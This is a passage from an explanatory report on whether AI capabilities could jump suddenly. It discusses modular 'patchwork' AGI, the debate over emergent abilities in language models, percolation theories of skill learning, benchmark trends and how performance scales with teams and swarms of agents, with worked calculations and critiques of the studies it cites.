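The specialists' advantage grows smoothly with the amount of data, so the formula contains no jump. It also assumes a router that makes almost no mistakes and a single model that cannot exploit the structure of the tasks, both of which favour the specialists. The derivation shows why specialisation could help, but it is not evidence that real groups of agents outperform single models.

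Agents with complementary skills also need a way to find and use one another. Tomašev and colleagues point to two standards, the Model Context Protocol and the Agent2Agent protocol, which let developers connect agents to tools and to other agents without building each connection separately. Linking each of 100 modules to every other one would take 4,950 custom connections. With a common standard, engineers would need only 100 adaptations, one per module.

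In the patchwork hypothesis, the timing depends largely on the cost of connecting agents. While that cost is high, the network stays sparse. If the cost falls close to zero, the result could be "hyper-adoption", in which the agent economy quickly becomes far more complex. Tomašev and colleagues also expect delays, because firms that adopted electricity and computers had to reorganise first, and their measured productivity dipped before it rose.

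Hyper-adoption would be more sudden if firms stood to save similar amounts. Suppose the cost of connecting an agent falls from $1,100 to $900. If 1,000 firms would each save between $900 and $1,100, all of them adopt during that drop. If their savings are spread evenly from nothing to $2,000, only 100 adopt during it. Falling costs can therefore cause a sudden change even if the agents don't improve, but the hypothesis includes no estimate of how firms' savings vary.

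If patchwork AGI arrives suddenly, the most plausible cause is a better orchestrator. Suppose each task has ten steps and each step succeeds 80% of the time, so the network completes 11% of its tasks. Replacing the specialist for one step with another that succeeds 99% of the time raises this to 13%. But if the failures came from sending steps to the wrong agent, a single software release could introduce an orchestrator that chooses correctly 99% of the time, which would improve all ten steps and raise the completion rate to 90%.

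The example assumes that the agents already have the necessary skills and that the old orchestrator wastes most of them. A better orchestrator wouldn't help with a step that no agent can do. Developers also improve orchestrators version by version. If successive versions choose correctly 85%, 90% and 95% of the time, the share of completed tasks rises to 20%, then 35%, then 60%.

The hypothesis is an argument with no new data, and it depends partly on single agents remaining limited. Tomašev and colleagues noted in December 2025 that most models could not manage software tasks that take a person more than three hours. In May 2026 METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimated that Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks that take a person at least 16 hours about half the time, as recorded in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. If one model can eventually perform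 all ten functions, connecting it to specialists may still save money or time, but it adds less ability. Researchers can measure whether teams of agents outperform their best member, and such comparisons are stronger evidence than the financial-report example.

The hypothesis avoids one strong objection to older accounts of a jump. On his blog Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson asked how the small project in Bostrom's account could become better at innovation than the rest of the world combined, when the rest of the world is already trying its best. In a patchwork, no project has to get ahead of the others, because the network consists of many firms' agents. But Hanson's point also suggests that firms will try useful combinations as soon as they are profitable, which would spread the gains over time.

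### Services and societies

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, proposed an earlier modular picture in a 2019 report. He expected very advanced AI to consist of many services, each limited to its own kind of task. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019) explains that he saw no self-improving agent in this picture because, although several services might each help with a part of AI research, human researchers would still have to apply the results and build something new. More services would make the researchers more productive without setting off a process that runs by itself.

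The services model is weakest where it relies on a human step, because nothing in it prevents a company from linking the services so that one turns another's findings into code and a third tests the code. People would then remain in the process only where they chose to, or where they could still do something the services could not. The model is more convincing as a way to organise AI safely than as evidence that AI development will stay organised that way.

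Drexler later revised part of this picture in *Reframing superintelligence LLMs 4 years*. He writes that he had envisioned specialised systems, but language models showed that one general technology could translate, summarise, answer medical questions and write code. Developers then adapt the general model to particular roles. This affects the calculation for complementary functions because they do not arrive one at a time. A better general model can improve all ten together, as a better orchestrator can. Capability might then climb steeply, but because of the new model rather than the accumulation of modules.

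*Emergence is Overrated* (2026) argues that AGI may already be arriving gradually as specialised abilities accumulate, with no moment of breakthrough. It describes human intelligence as mostly brittle expertise in particular fields, and therefore counts an "archipelago" of specialised AI experts as general intelligence. This is largely an argument about what to call general intelligence. It does little to show how quickly the abilities of the whole would grow if someone connected the experts, because connecting them could make it possible to do tasks that need two experts working together.

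Evans and colleagues emphasise the connections between components. They regard earlier leaps in intelligence as the appearance of new social units, and give the example of a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding what the accounting system did for the economy. They call the system "functionally more intelligent than he was". They expect AI to develop in the same way, through billions of people and eventually trillions of agents, with intelligence "growing like a city". Despite the title of their article, their account does not require a critical point, since cities can change a society completely without the change beginning at a particular population.

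The article is mostly argument, but it also reports an earlier experiment by Evans, Agüera y Arcas and others on two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The models' reasoning often took the form of a debate between perspectives that questioned and checked one another. The researchers deliberately strengthened this pattern and concluded from the change in accuracy that it helps cause the models' advantage on hard problems. Training that rewarded only correct answers also made the debates more common.

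This experiment is better evidence than a historical analogy because the researchers intervened and observed the effect. But the conversation they studied took place inside one model. The result supports the idea that disagreement and checking improve reasoning, and suggests that a single model can supply some of the benefit of separate agents. The article reports no point at which adding perspectives suddenly raised accuracy.

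Bostrom's account of collective intelligence helps specify where connection should help. He writes that groups do well on problems that people can split into parts, solve in parallel and check separately, such as building a space shuttle. They do much less well when the parts depend closely on one another. Bostrom doubts, for example, that an office building full of hack writers could produce the equal of *In Search of Lost Time*, which a single genius wrote. If he is right, adding a thousand agents to a network could greatly improve its results on some tasks without improving them at all on others.

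Bostrom also judged that networks and organisations are hard to improve. He estimated that enormous efforts raise humanity's total capacity by perhaps no more than a couple of per cent a year, and that even a radical change in organisation would produce only a slow takeoff, because human organisations work at human speed. That limit would not apply to the fully automated corporations described in *From AGI to ASI*, in which AI agents form a group with aims of its own. Such corporations could reorganise faster than human ones, though they might find it no easier to divide up a problem whose parts are closely connected.

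### When added complexity lowers performance

All these accounts assume that another component either helps or does nothing. *Over the Edge of Chaos?* (Susnjak, McIntosh and colleagues, 2024) explores whether an AI system could become too complex and start to perform erratically. The paper draws on the hypothesis that the brain works best at the boundary between order and disorder and malfunctions beyond it, as in an epileptic seizure.

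One simulation represents an AI system as a set of 2, 5, 10 or 20 benchmark scores between 0 and 1. The average score stands for both the system's capability and its complexity. The scores tend to rise while the average is below 0.8, but above that each score moves up or down at random. The simulated systems therefore improved steadily until they reached 0.8 and then became erratic. A method that uses the spread of scores to detect this change did so within ten time steps in about 63% of new runs with two benchmarks and about 96% with twenty.

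The simulation's result follows from its rules, because the formula that updates the scores includes the instability above the threshold of 0.8. Susnjak and colleagues acknowledge that they set this threshold arbitrarily. The simulation shows how one might detect such a transition if it occurred, but it provides no evidence that real AI systems have one. Equating complexity with benchmark scores is also doubtful, because a simpler system can score higher than a more complicated one.

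Susnjak and colleagues themselves thought language models were more likely to level off than to cross the threshold. The models have not levelled off so far. The best score on the Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, rose from 142 in December 2024 to 167 in September 2026.

Extra components can lower performance even without a critical point. If every task has to pass through every module and each module works 99% of the time, a system of ten modules completes 90% of its tasks and a system of 100 completes 37%. Adding a module to such a chain lets the system do tasks that need the new function, but it also makes some tasks fail that worked before. The addition helps only if the gain is larger than the loss, so a component that greatly improves a system lacking its function can slightly worsen one that already has it.

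## Have AI models gained abilities suddenly as they grew?

Most of the evidence on sudden gains in capability comes from single models, because developers train the same kind of model at several sizes and give every size the same tests. Language models learn to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text, and a model's loss measures how badly it predicts. Loss falls smoothly as developers add training text and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), but researchers disagree about whether abilities improve smoothly too.

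### Abilities that only large models had

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if small models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the small models' results. The paper describes the change as a phase transition and cites Huberman and Hogg's 1987 paper for the idea. For example, on a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, OpenAI's GPT-3 models with fewer than 13 billion parameters scored close to zero, while the 13-billion-parameter version did far better. Google's LaMDA models showed the same jump at 68 billion.

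Some techniques also began to help only in large models. Asking a model to write out its reasoning worked better than asking for the answer directly only once models reached around 100 billion parameters. Training models to follow instructions improved performance on new tasks in models with around 100 billion parameters but worsened it in those with 8 billion or fewer. Another group soon got instruction training to work in smaller models of a different design, so that threshold depended on the method as well as on size.

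GPT-3 also failed a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the version with 175 billion parameters did no better than guessing, and its developers suspected that the design was at fault. Google's PaLM, which had a similar design, later passed the test at 540 billion parameters, so GPT-3's repeated failures were poor evidence of a permanent limit. But the next-largest PaLM model had only 62 billion parameters and used about a tenth of the training compute. With a gap this wide, we cannot tell whether performance jumped or rose steadily between the two sizes.

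### How the choice of score can create a jump

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many sudden jumps in ability come from the researcher's choice of score. They looked at addition again and scored each answer by how many of its digits were right. By that measure, Quanta Magazine reported, accuracy rose steadily with model size and the jump disappeared.

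Suppose a model has to multiply two four-digit numbers whose product has eight digits. If its loss on each digit is ℓ, it gets a digit right with probability e^(−ℓ). If errors are independent, it gets all eight right with probability e^(−8ℓ). Suppose also that ℓ halves each time the model grows tenfold.

| Parameters | Loss per digit (ℓ) | Digits right | Whole answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1.6 | 20% | 0.0003% |
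| 100 million | 0.8 | 45% | 0.2% |
| 1 billion | 0.4 | 67% | 4% |
| 10 billion | 0.2 | 82% | 20% |
| 100 billion | 0.1 | 90% | 45% |
| 1 trillion | 0.05 | 95% | 67% |

A developer who had trained only the models with 100 million, 1 billion and 100 billion parameters would see them get 0.2%, 4% and 45% of whole answers right. On a test of 100 questions, the smallest model would usually score zero. The same three models get 45%, 67% and 90% of the digits right, which looks like ordinary progress.

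The last column repeats the one before it three rows later, because asking for eight digits instead of one multiplies the loss by eight, and three tenfold increases in size divide it by eight. The stricter score therefore rises at larger sizes, but no more steeply.

Schaeffer told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) that bigger models do perform better but that there is no evidence that "the whole is greater than the sum of its parts". That is a fair conclusion about what happens inside the models, but it is less reassuring about their effects. A bookkeeper can't use an invoice total with seven correct digits out of eight. For a firm deciding whether to automate a job, the all-or-nothing score may therefore be the right one, and by that score the model does become useful late and fairly quickly.

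Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this argument. They warned that scoring only exact answers can make gradual improvement look like a jump. On all six tasks they checked, the loss on the correct answer improved even among small models whose scores were still close to chance. But they considered scoring an incomplete explanation, partly because some of the jumps occurred on multiple-choice tests, where an answer isn't a series of steps that must all be right.

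### Evidence that some thresholds are real

A smooth score can also mislead. Suppose a model has to add 10 and 11. A score that measures how far each digit is from the correct one rates 22 and 11 as equally good answers, because each has one digit that is off by one. But the correct answer is 21, so 22 is off by only one while 11 is off by ten. Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024) use this example in *A Percolation Model of Emergence* to argue that anyone can invent a smooth score if they ignore what the task requires.

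Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) give the most thorough reply in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, then compared each model's loss with its results on 12 sets of questions. Models with the same loss performed about equally well, regardless of their size or the amount of training text.

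On eight of the 12 sets, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. The other four contained exam questions and mathematical word problems in English and Chinese. On those, the models did no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then their scores gradually climbed. Du and colleagues suspect the difference comes from difficulty rather than format, since one of the eight easier sets also used similar multiple-choice questions.

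They repeated the analysis of the exam questions with two smooth scores and still found the threshold. The first score was the probability that the model gave to the correct option. The second, the Brier score, adds up the squared errors in the probabilities for all the options, so lower is better. It improved before the threshold, but a model can improve it without knowing the subject, by becoming less confident. With four options, a model that puts all its confidence in one option at random averages 1.5, while one that gives each option 25% scores 0.75. The models in the experiment did no better than 0.75 until they reached the threshold.

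This is good evidence that the choice of score doesn't explain every late start. The curve still bent rather than jumped, much like the size of a giant component, which grows from zero once a network passes its critical point. The value of 2.2 applies only to this study, because loss depends on the training text and how a developer splits it into tokens. Du and colleagues add that larger models may not pass any further thresholds.

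Some tasks require a minimum number of layers, the stages through which a transformer passes its input. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* had already suggested that a task with many sequential steps might need a model with at least a proportional number of layers. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) studies a retrieval task that a transformer can solve at a given difficulty only if it has enough layers. The paper calls this a very strong counterargument to the mirage claim. It does show that at least one real threshold exists, but on a task that isolates the need for more layers. A model that writes down intermediate results can pass them through the same layers again, so a shortage of layers may matter less in practice.

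There is also evidence that models can lose abilities abruptly. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) covers experiments on quantisation, which saves memory by storing each parameter less precisely. Performance collapses past a certain level of compression, and larger models can be compressed further before this happens. In October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still described the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

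### When the parts are facts and skills

Some researchers use the mathematics of networks to explain late improvement. In these networks, each node is a fact or skill inside one model, and a link between two nodes means that they appeared together in the model's training.

Lubana and colleagues tested such an explanation on a language they had invented, so that they knew all its rules. Its sentences followed a fixed grammar. Its 900 nouns and 18,000 properties fell into ten classes, and a noun could go only with properties in its own class, so a man could walk but a telephone could not. In the training text, a noun appeared with only about 15% of the properties in its class. The transformer had to write sentences, put scrambled ones in order and build sentences around given words.

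The model learned in three phases. After about 100 training steps, it wrote grammatical sentences. At around 1,000 steps, its accuracy in matching subjects and objects with verbs rose from almost zero to nearly perfect, and its results on the other two tasks jumped shortly afterwards. Its accuracy with descriptive properties, such as "tall", stayed just above 10%, the rate expected from guessing among ten classes. After roughly 10,000 steps this accuracy began to rise too, though more slowly, and eventually reached 30–35%. Remembering the pairs in the training text would have given at most 20%, so the model must have inferred pairs it had never seen.

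Lubana and colleagues explain the third phase by percolation. Draw a link between a noun and a property whenever the model has seen them together. If "man" and "lawyer" share one property, the model can guess that they share others, and longer paths allow more distant guesses. A giant component forms once the number of links passes roughly

√(number of nouns × number of properties).

For one class with 90 nouns and 1,800 properties, that is about 400 of the 162,000 possible pairs. After that point, the model can connect a fixed share of all the pairs even though it has seen very few of them.

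The theory predicts that four times as many properties should double the training needed before the third phase begins. The point at which accuracy on descriptive properties began to rise shifted as predicted. But for unscrambling sentences that contained such properties, the training needed grew as the number of properties to the power 1.5 instead of 0.5, so four times as many properties required eight times the training. Lubana and colleagues have no explanation for this. When they doubled the number of nouns, the power rose to nearly 2.

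The successful prediction is still impressive, because it came from a theory of networks and concerned a model's measured accuracy. But it describes how the threshold moves when the language changes, and does not test whether the theory puts the threshold in the right place. The theory's transition is also continuous.

Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, start from similar assumptions but conclude that skills emerge more gradually. They assume that understanding each piece of text requires a few randomly chosen skills, such as working out what a pronoun refers to or knowing that demonstrations can turn violent. They measure a model's understanding of a piece by its answers to multiple-choice questions about it.

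Part of any model's loss is unavoidable because writers could often have chosen a different next word. Only the rest reflects misunderstanding. In the formula that Arora and Goyal use, increasing the training text from 100 billion to 1 trillion tokens lowers a very large model's total loss by about 8% but nearly halves the avoidable part. A small drop in total loss can therefore hide a large improvement in the model's understanding.

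Suppose a model makes mistakes on 10% of the pieces, and a model ten times larger, trained on ten times as much text, makes mistakes on 5%. If the pieces are joined at random into pairs, the larger model makes a mistake on at most 10% of the pairs, which is the smaller model's rate on single pieces. Each pair requires twice as many skills as a single piece, and these skills can be grouped in twos. The theory's guarantee for single skills in the smaller model therefore holds for combinations of two skills in the larger one. After a second tenfold increase in size and text, it holds for combinations of four skills, and after a third, for combinations of eight.

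With 10,000 skills there are about 400 trillion combinations of four, far more than any training text could contain. If a model can handle even a tenth of them, it must be combining skills in ways it has never seen. This would be a large gain in ability without a critical point, and Arora and Goyal say that "slow emergence" is the more correct term for most tasks. Their result is a minimum, so real models could improve faster. It also rests on assumptions nobody has directly checked, such as that texts combine skills at random and that the questions capture nearly all of a model's misunderstandings.

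*An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) also uses a network of skills, but its theory contains a phase transition, partly because it defines having an ability differently. In this theory, a model can do a task only if a path connects every pair of skills that the task needs. Arora and Goyal instead measure the share of questions a model gets right, which can rise gradually. Defining ability by paths brings in the threshold of a random network, so a jump in such a theory is little evidence of jumps in real models until someone shows that real models need those paths.

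### A small model learning to spell

A sudden transition might be easier to study in a model small enough to train many times. In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, Hong and Hong (2025) trained a transformer with 3.6 million parameters to predict Shakespeare's text one character at a time. They trained it from five random starting points and sampled its writing as it learned.

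Between about steps 230 and 250, the average length of the model's correct words rose from around 1.5 characters to 2.5. The variety of misspelled words peaked at about the same time and then collapsed. For example, the model often wrote "y" early on, then briefly "yo", and finally "you". The loss fell smoothly throughout. Hong and Hong conclude that the model reorganised itself abruptly, and they argue that Schaeffer and colleagues' criticism doesn't apply because their own measures are continuous.

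That defence is weak, because all of these measures depend on the same sorting of the same text into correct and incorrect words, so their agreement is little extra evidence. A word counts as correct only if every letter is right, which is the kind of all-or-nothing score that the criticism is about. The usual sampling method also chose the most likely next character each time, so a tiny change in the probabilities could switch the output from one spelling to another.

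The paper is also inconsistent about when the change happens. It mostly gives steps 230 to 250, but its lists of common words place the transition at step 350. Hong and Hong acknowledge that they used one model and one text, and they leave the most informative test, training larger versions of the model, for later. A true phase transition becomes sharper as the system grows, and that test would show whether this one does.

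### Applying this to networks of modules

When developers train a larger model, they adjust all of its parameters together, so its parts can adapt to one another. A firm that adds a module to its bookkeeping system usually leaves the other modules unchanged. The new module might therefore add less capability than enlarging a single model by the same amount. It might also add more, if it supplies something that the model could never have learned.

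Size was not the critical quantity even within single models. Du and colleagues note that a LLaMA model from Meta with 13 billion parameters could outperform GPT-3, with 175 billion, on a broad set of exam questions, because it was trained on more text, which its developers had filtered better. If the number of parameters doesn't determine the threshold for new abilities in one model, there is little reason to expect the number of modules to determine it in a network. A network of separately trained modules also has no single loss that could be used to define the threshold instead.

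The percolation result also should be applied to modules with care. Once a transformer has learned that two facts belong together, it can use that link with almost no extra computation, whereas messages between modules take computing power and can introduce errors. The effect of scoring carries over more easily, because a task that needs ten working functions, like an answer that needs eight correct digits, fails if any one of them is wrong.

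Arora and Goyal's theory could count against a sudden jump in capability from connecting modules. If each tenfold increase in scale doubles the number of skills that one model can combine, larger models will need fewer specialist modules.

### Steady overall progress and sudden test results

The best score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index has risen faster over time, but without an obvious jump. It was 126 in March 2023 and grew by about 9 points a year until December 2024, then by about 14 a year until September 2026. Since August 2025 the pace has been about 16 points a year. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, from Epoch AI, dates the faster growth to April 2024.

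Scores on ARC-AGI-3 give a very different impression. The benchmark consists of game-like environments, all of which people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.5%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July. The foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that OpenAI's newest model had scored 62.7% on 3 September.

Both records can be accurate, because an index pools tests that models master at different times. For example, an index might average 20 tests. The best score on each test goes from 0% to 100% within six months, and scores on a new test start rising every three months. Someone following a single test would see a sudden breakthrough, while the average would rise by about 20 points a year.

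Percentages also make steady progress look uneven. The best model's score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.5% in March to 30.2% four months later in July, then to 62.7% in September, only six weeks after that. Expressed as odds of success, those scores are about 1 to 199, 1 to 2.3 and 1.7 to 1, so the odds roughly tripled each month in both periods. Three results from different models cannot establish a rule, but they give no sign that progress on the test sped up over the summer.

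Tripling every month is still extremely fast, and the overall index rose only about seven points in the same period. Developers may have worked on this kind of task once the benchmark was public. A test of a narrow set of skills can also go from nearly impossible to fairly easy with a modest improvement in those skills.

The foundation ran GPT-6 Astra a second time on the same day, with different software connecting the model to the games. The 62.7% score came from the standard software, which the foundation uses for comparisons because it works the same way with every developer's models. The model scored 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view. The model was the same both times, so changing one surrounding component produced this large gain. Keeping track of earlier moves probably matters more in these games than in most other work, and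 the same features might add far less elsewhere.

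## How much does an AI system gain from more agents?

Better features for managing context raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 without any change to the model. Developers can also leave a model unchanged and run more copies of it. A swarm is a large group of agents, usually copies of the same model, that work on one task. If capability jumps at some critical number of agents, experiments with swarms are the most direct way to find it.

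More agents could help in three ways. Ten agents might read a firm's invoices sooner than one. They might make fewer mistakes if some check the others' work. Together, they might also finish a job that one agent could never finish, however long it ran. Only this third gain expands what AI can do, so it matters most to the claim that connecting agents sharply raises capability. Experiments often mix the three gains, because a faster team also gets more done before the test ends.

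### How much faster is a swarm?

N agents together make progress N^λ times as fast as one agent, where λ is their parallelisation exponent. (This λ is unrelated to the one in the model of spreading habits.) Ten agents are ten times as fast as one if λ = 1, and no faster if λ = 0. Economists use the same exponent for teams of people and call it the "stepping on toes" parameter, because people working on the same problem get in one another's way.

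Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, estimated λ for swarms of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a post called *Swarm Scaling*. The newsletter Understanding AI gives his estimate as 0.5 to 0.7, which Ord considers very much in line with economists' estimates for human teams. In *Import AI 475*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) quotes one of Ord's comparisons, in which a swarm of four agents needed about twice as many tokens in total as a single agent to reach the same performance. Each of the four therefore used about half as many tokens as the single agent. Because they ran in parallel, they could in theory finish in half the time, which corresponds to a λ of 0.5.

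| Agents | Speed-up at λ = 0.5 | At λ = 0.6 | At λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 4 | 5 |
| 100 | 10 | 16 | 25 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 250 | 630 |

At λ = 0.5, 10,000 agents finish a job 100 times as fast as one agent but use 100 times as many tokens. At λ = 0.7, they use about 16 times as many as one agent.

If λ is constant, there is no critical point. In Ord's range, each doubling of the swarm multiplies its speed by 1.4 to 1.6, whether it grows from two agents to four or from 5,000 to 10,000. For progress to curve upwards as agents are added, λ would have to exceed 1 over some range, so that ten times as many agents made more than ten times as much progress. Anyone who has measured a swarm at several sizes can check for this.

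In practice, λ is more likely to fall as a swarm grows, because extra researchers help only while they have different useful tasks that they can do at the same time and whose results they can combine. Two copies of the same paper are worth no more than one. Epoch AI points out that the standard growth models instead assume that any number of people can share the work, so that doubling the researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion.

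Suppose 1% of a job has to happen in sequence and the rest divides perfectly. Ten agents are then 9.2 times as fast as one, which suggests a λ of 0.96. A hundred agents are 50 times as fast. Ten thousand agents are only 99 times as fast, compared with the roughly 7,000 times we would expect by extrapolating from the first ten, and no number of agents could reach 100. Ord's range is therefore a risky guide to swarms much larger than the ones he analysed.

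Chai (2026), in *Predictable Swarm Scaling*, simulates tasks of this kind as networks of steps, where a step can start only after all the steps it builds on are complete. When an agent runs out of ready steps, a coordinator starts a new agent on one that is ready. Chai scores a run either by the share of steps it completes or by the best result among them. The right score depends on the task, because a search for a good recipe needs one excellent result, while a program needs every part to work. However many agents work on the program, it takes at least as long as its longest chain of dependent steps. The simulation can help an engineer choose how to organise a swarm, but it does not measure how well real agents cooperate.

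### Ten agents or a hundred

Anthropic compared different-sized groups of Claude Opus 5.5 agents and published the results in the model's system card, a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks. According to Understanding AI, the card shows the biggest gain between one agent and ten, with much smaller gains beyond that. With two hours to work, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller groups caught up when given more time.

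Beyond ten agents, the extra ones mainly saved time, but a deadline can make saved time look like a new ability. Suppose a job takes one agent 24 hours and λ is 0.6. Ten agents need about six hours, 30 need about three and 100 need about an hour and a half. In a two-hour test, the groups of 10 and 30 fail and the group of 100 succeeds, so there appears to be a threshold, which the formula puts at 63 agents. The threshold drops to 20 agents if the test allows four hours, and to one if it allows 24. Because the threshold moves with the deadline, it is a result of how the test is set up, much as the late jumps in the multiplication example came from scoring only whole answers.

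Teams can also be slower than a single agent. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza and colleagues, October 2026) tested teams on ProgramBench, a set of 200 programming tasks. In each task, the agents get a program they can run but whose code they cannot read, along with its documentation, and must write a new program that behaves the same way. A lead agent divided the work among four or five others, all of them running GPT-5.6 Sol.

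The teams scored higher than a single agent but took 1.4 to 3.8 times as long. They made 44 to 140 tool calls per task, compared with about 20 for the single agent. In the slowest teams, the lead waited while the others worked. In the fastest teams, the lead kept working and was given little guidance. This lowered their scores by about six points, because the lead often acted on partial results or ended the task before the others had finished. Ord's calculation of time saved assumes that agents work in parallel, which these teams often didn't do.

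### Fewer mistakes

The simplest way to use many agents is to give them all the same task separately and keep the best answer. If each succeeds with probability p, independently, and someone can recognise a correct answer, the chance that at least one of N agents succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If one attempt in a thousand succeeds on a very hard task, ten agents that each try once will solve it 1% of the time, 100 agents 10%, 1,000 agents 63% and 10,000 agents almost always. Each agent adds less than the one before, with the first adding 0.1 percentage points and the thousandth 0.04. On a chart that spaces the four group sizes evenly, though, success seems to take off somewhere after 100 agents. The agents never exchange a message, so a curve like this is no evidence that connecting them helps. A single agent that kept trying would also solve the task, after about a thousand attempts on average.

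If nobody can recognise the right answer, the agents might vote. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each of 1,001 agents is right 55% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is then right about 99.9% of the time. If each agent is right only 45% of the time, the majority is almost always wrong. The threshold is at 50% accuracy for each agent, and adding agents only makes it sharper. A slightly better model could therefore make a large voting group reliable suddenly. As with the ten functions earlier, this effect depends on independent errors, but copies of one model often make the same mistakes.

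Neither method needs the agents to work together. In *Local Work, Global Progress*, Ilin and Richtárik (2026) studied a task that does. Several agents plan routes for robots that share a floor. Each agent controls some of the robots, and a coordinator checks every proposed change against the whole plan. A team of three agents found collision-free plans in every run, and its plans were better than those of a single agent that controlled all the robots. Without information about collisions between their own robots and those of other agents, the same team rarely avoided collisions. This supports a modest version of the second proposition, since the right connection between three agents let them succeed at a task they otherwise usually failed.

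On a larger routing task, six agents finished their search about twice as fast as one, in the median. That corresponds to a λ of about 0.4, a little below Ord's range. The theory in the same paper helps explain why teams fall short of a sixfold speed-up. The coordinator can safely combine changes only if they do not interfere. In each round, it can accept all six agents' work if no part of the task affects any other, but only one agent's change if every part affects every other. When Ilin and Richtárik let the coordinator test combinations of interfering changes and keep those that worked, the search time fell by about 30%.

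Some improvements also require two parts to change together. For example, two programs may exchange data in a format that neither can alter alone without breaking the connection. In this kind of team, agents that can each change only their own part will never find such an improvement, no matter how many there are.

### Why the studies disagree

Whether a team can beat a single agent with the same resources is harder to answer, and depends heavily on how researchers count resources. In a September preprint, *Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent*, Dylan, Brennan and colleagues (2026) object that comparisons usually give a team and a single agent the same number of attempts at a task. A team of a planner, an executor and a critic may call the model two or three times at each step, while a single agent calls it once.

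Much of the apparent benefit of adding agents can come from the extra computing power they use. Suppose a single agent succeeds half the time, and a team that uses three times the computing power succeeds 80% of the time. If a test can recognise success, the single agent could use the same computing power as the team to make three independent attempts, and would succeed 87.5% of the time.

Dylan and colleagues gave a team of agents and a single agent the same number of model calls for improving their instructions, then tested both on 134 tasks in a simulated household. The team completed 76.9% of the tasks and the single agent 75.4%. The team solved nine tasks that the single agent failed, and failed seven that the single agent solved, a difference that chance easily explains. The team had no clear advantage even though it used 1.8 times as many calls per task during the test. On 80 online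 shopping tasks, the team's average score was lower (0.185 vs. 0.245), though chance could also explain this.

The experiment shows that dividing a model's work into roles does not automatically help. The critic, for instance, never changed the executor's decision. But the results are weak evidence about a thousand copies of a frontier model, because all three roles used the same model with only 7 billion parameters, and nobody had trained it to work in a team. The test was also too small to rule out a modest benefit. Its results on the household tasks are compatible with anything from a loss of about 4 percentage points to a gain of about 7.

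The ProgramBench study asked a different question from the other study, so their findings conflict less than they seem to. Samway and colleagues wanted to know where additional money brings the largest gain. They did not match budgets, and their teams cost three to seven times as much as a single agent. Using the extra agents for planning raised the score by 3.8 points per additional $100, compared with at most 2.4 points for any other use. A lead agent that delegated only the planning matched one that delegated everything, at half the cost.

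Adding planners kept improving the results as the team grew, because the agents first have to find out what the mystery program does, and several can explore different parts of its behaviour at once. Adding agents to write or test code stopped helping beyond four. More writers split the program into more files for the lead agent to fit together, and more testers found little new. On another benchmark, each task came with an outline of the program, so there was less to discover, and extra agents helped most by writing code. A single λ for "coding" would hide how the gain varies with the agents' role and the task.

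Whether adding agents helps or hurts can also depend on which agents a developer adds and what job they get. A strong lead model with cheap planners gained almost half as much as a team made up entirely of strong models, for about 14% of the added cost. But when cheap agents wrote code, the team did worse than the strong model alone. The gains were also smaller on harder tasks, though one would expect the opposite if teams mainly helped with tasks a single agent couldn't do.

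The best evidence that they sometimes do comes from a paper that researchers at Microsoft Research and UC Berkeley released on 17 September 2026. According to Understanding AI, teams scored higher than single agents on certain benchmarks even when the single agents had plenty of time and resources, and on one task only a team succeeded. Faster work alone does not explain that result, so it is the kind of gain that the second proposition requires. But it is only one task, and an agent that fails every time in an experiment might occasionally succeed if given more attempts.

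The teams in that paper helped most on long tasks where agents could check their progress along the way. *Goal-Aware Dynamic Multi-Agent Collaboration for Long-Horizon Tasks* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives one possible reason. A single agent keeps a record of everything it has done, and as this record grew from about five steps to about 30, the share relevant to the current step fell from 33% to 14%. Several agents could each keep a shorter, more relevant record.

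But separate records cause problems too. Shen and colleagues tested six ways of organising a team on 45 command-line tasks. The agents in these teams went off track two to five times as often as a single agent, nearly always because they repeated something an agent had already tried. Between 4% and 30% of the messages they received were irrelevant to them. An AI model made these judgements, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the results show how an extra agent can add work without helping to finish the task.

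Better organisation can recover some of the loss. In *AutoSwarm* (Li, Li and Huang, 2026), the system holds back each piece of work until a reviewer has accepted the results it depends on, which stops one agent's mistake from spreading to the next. It completed more tasks than single agents in programming, planning and finance. This kind of improvement can happen without adding agents, as the earlier discussion of orchestrators suggested.

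An agent's limited memory could produce a true threshold. Suppose a job requires keeping five million tokens in view at once, and each agent can hold one million. Four agents cannot do the job, but five might if they share information well enough. Jobs vary in size, though, so their thresholds would lie at different numbers of agents, and the range of feasible jobs would widen gradually. An agent can also handle some jobs that exceed its memory by writing notes to a file and reading them later.

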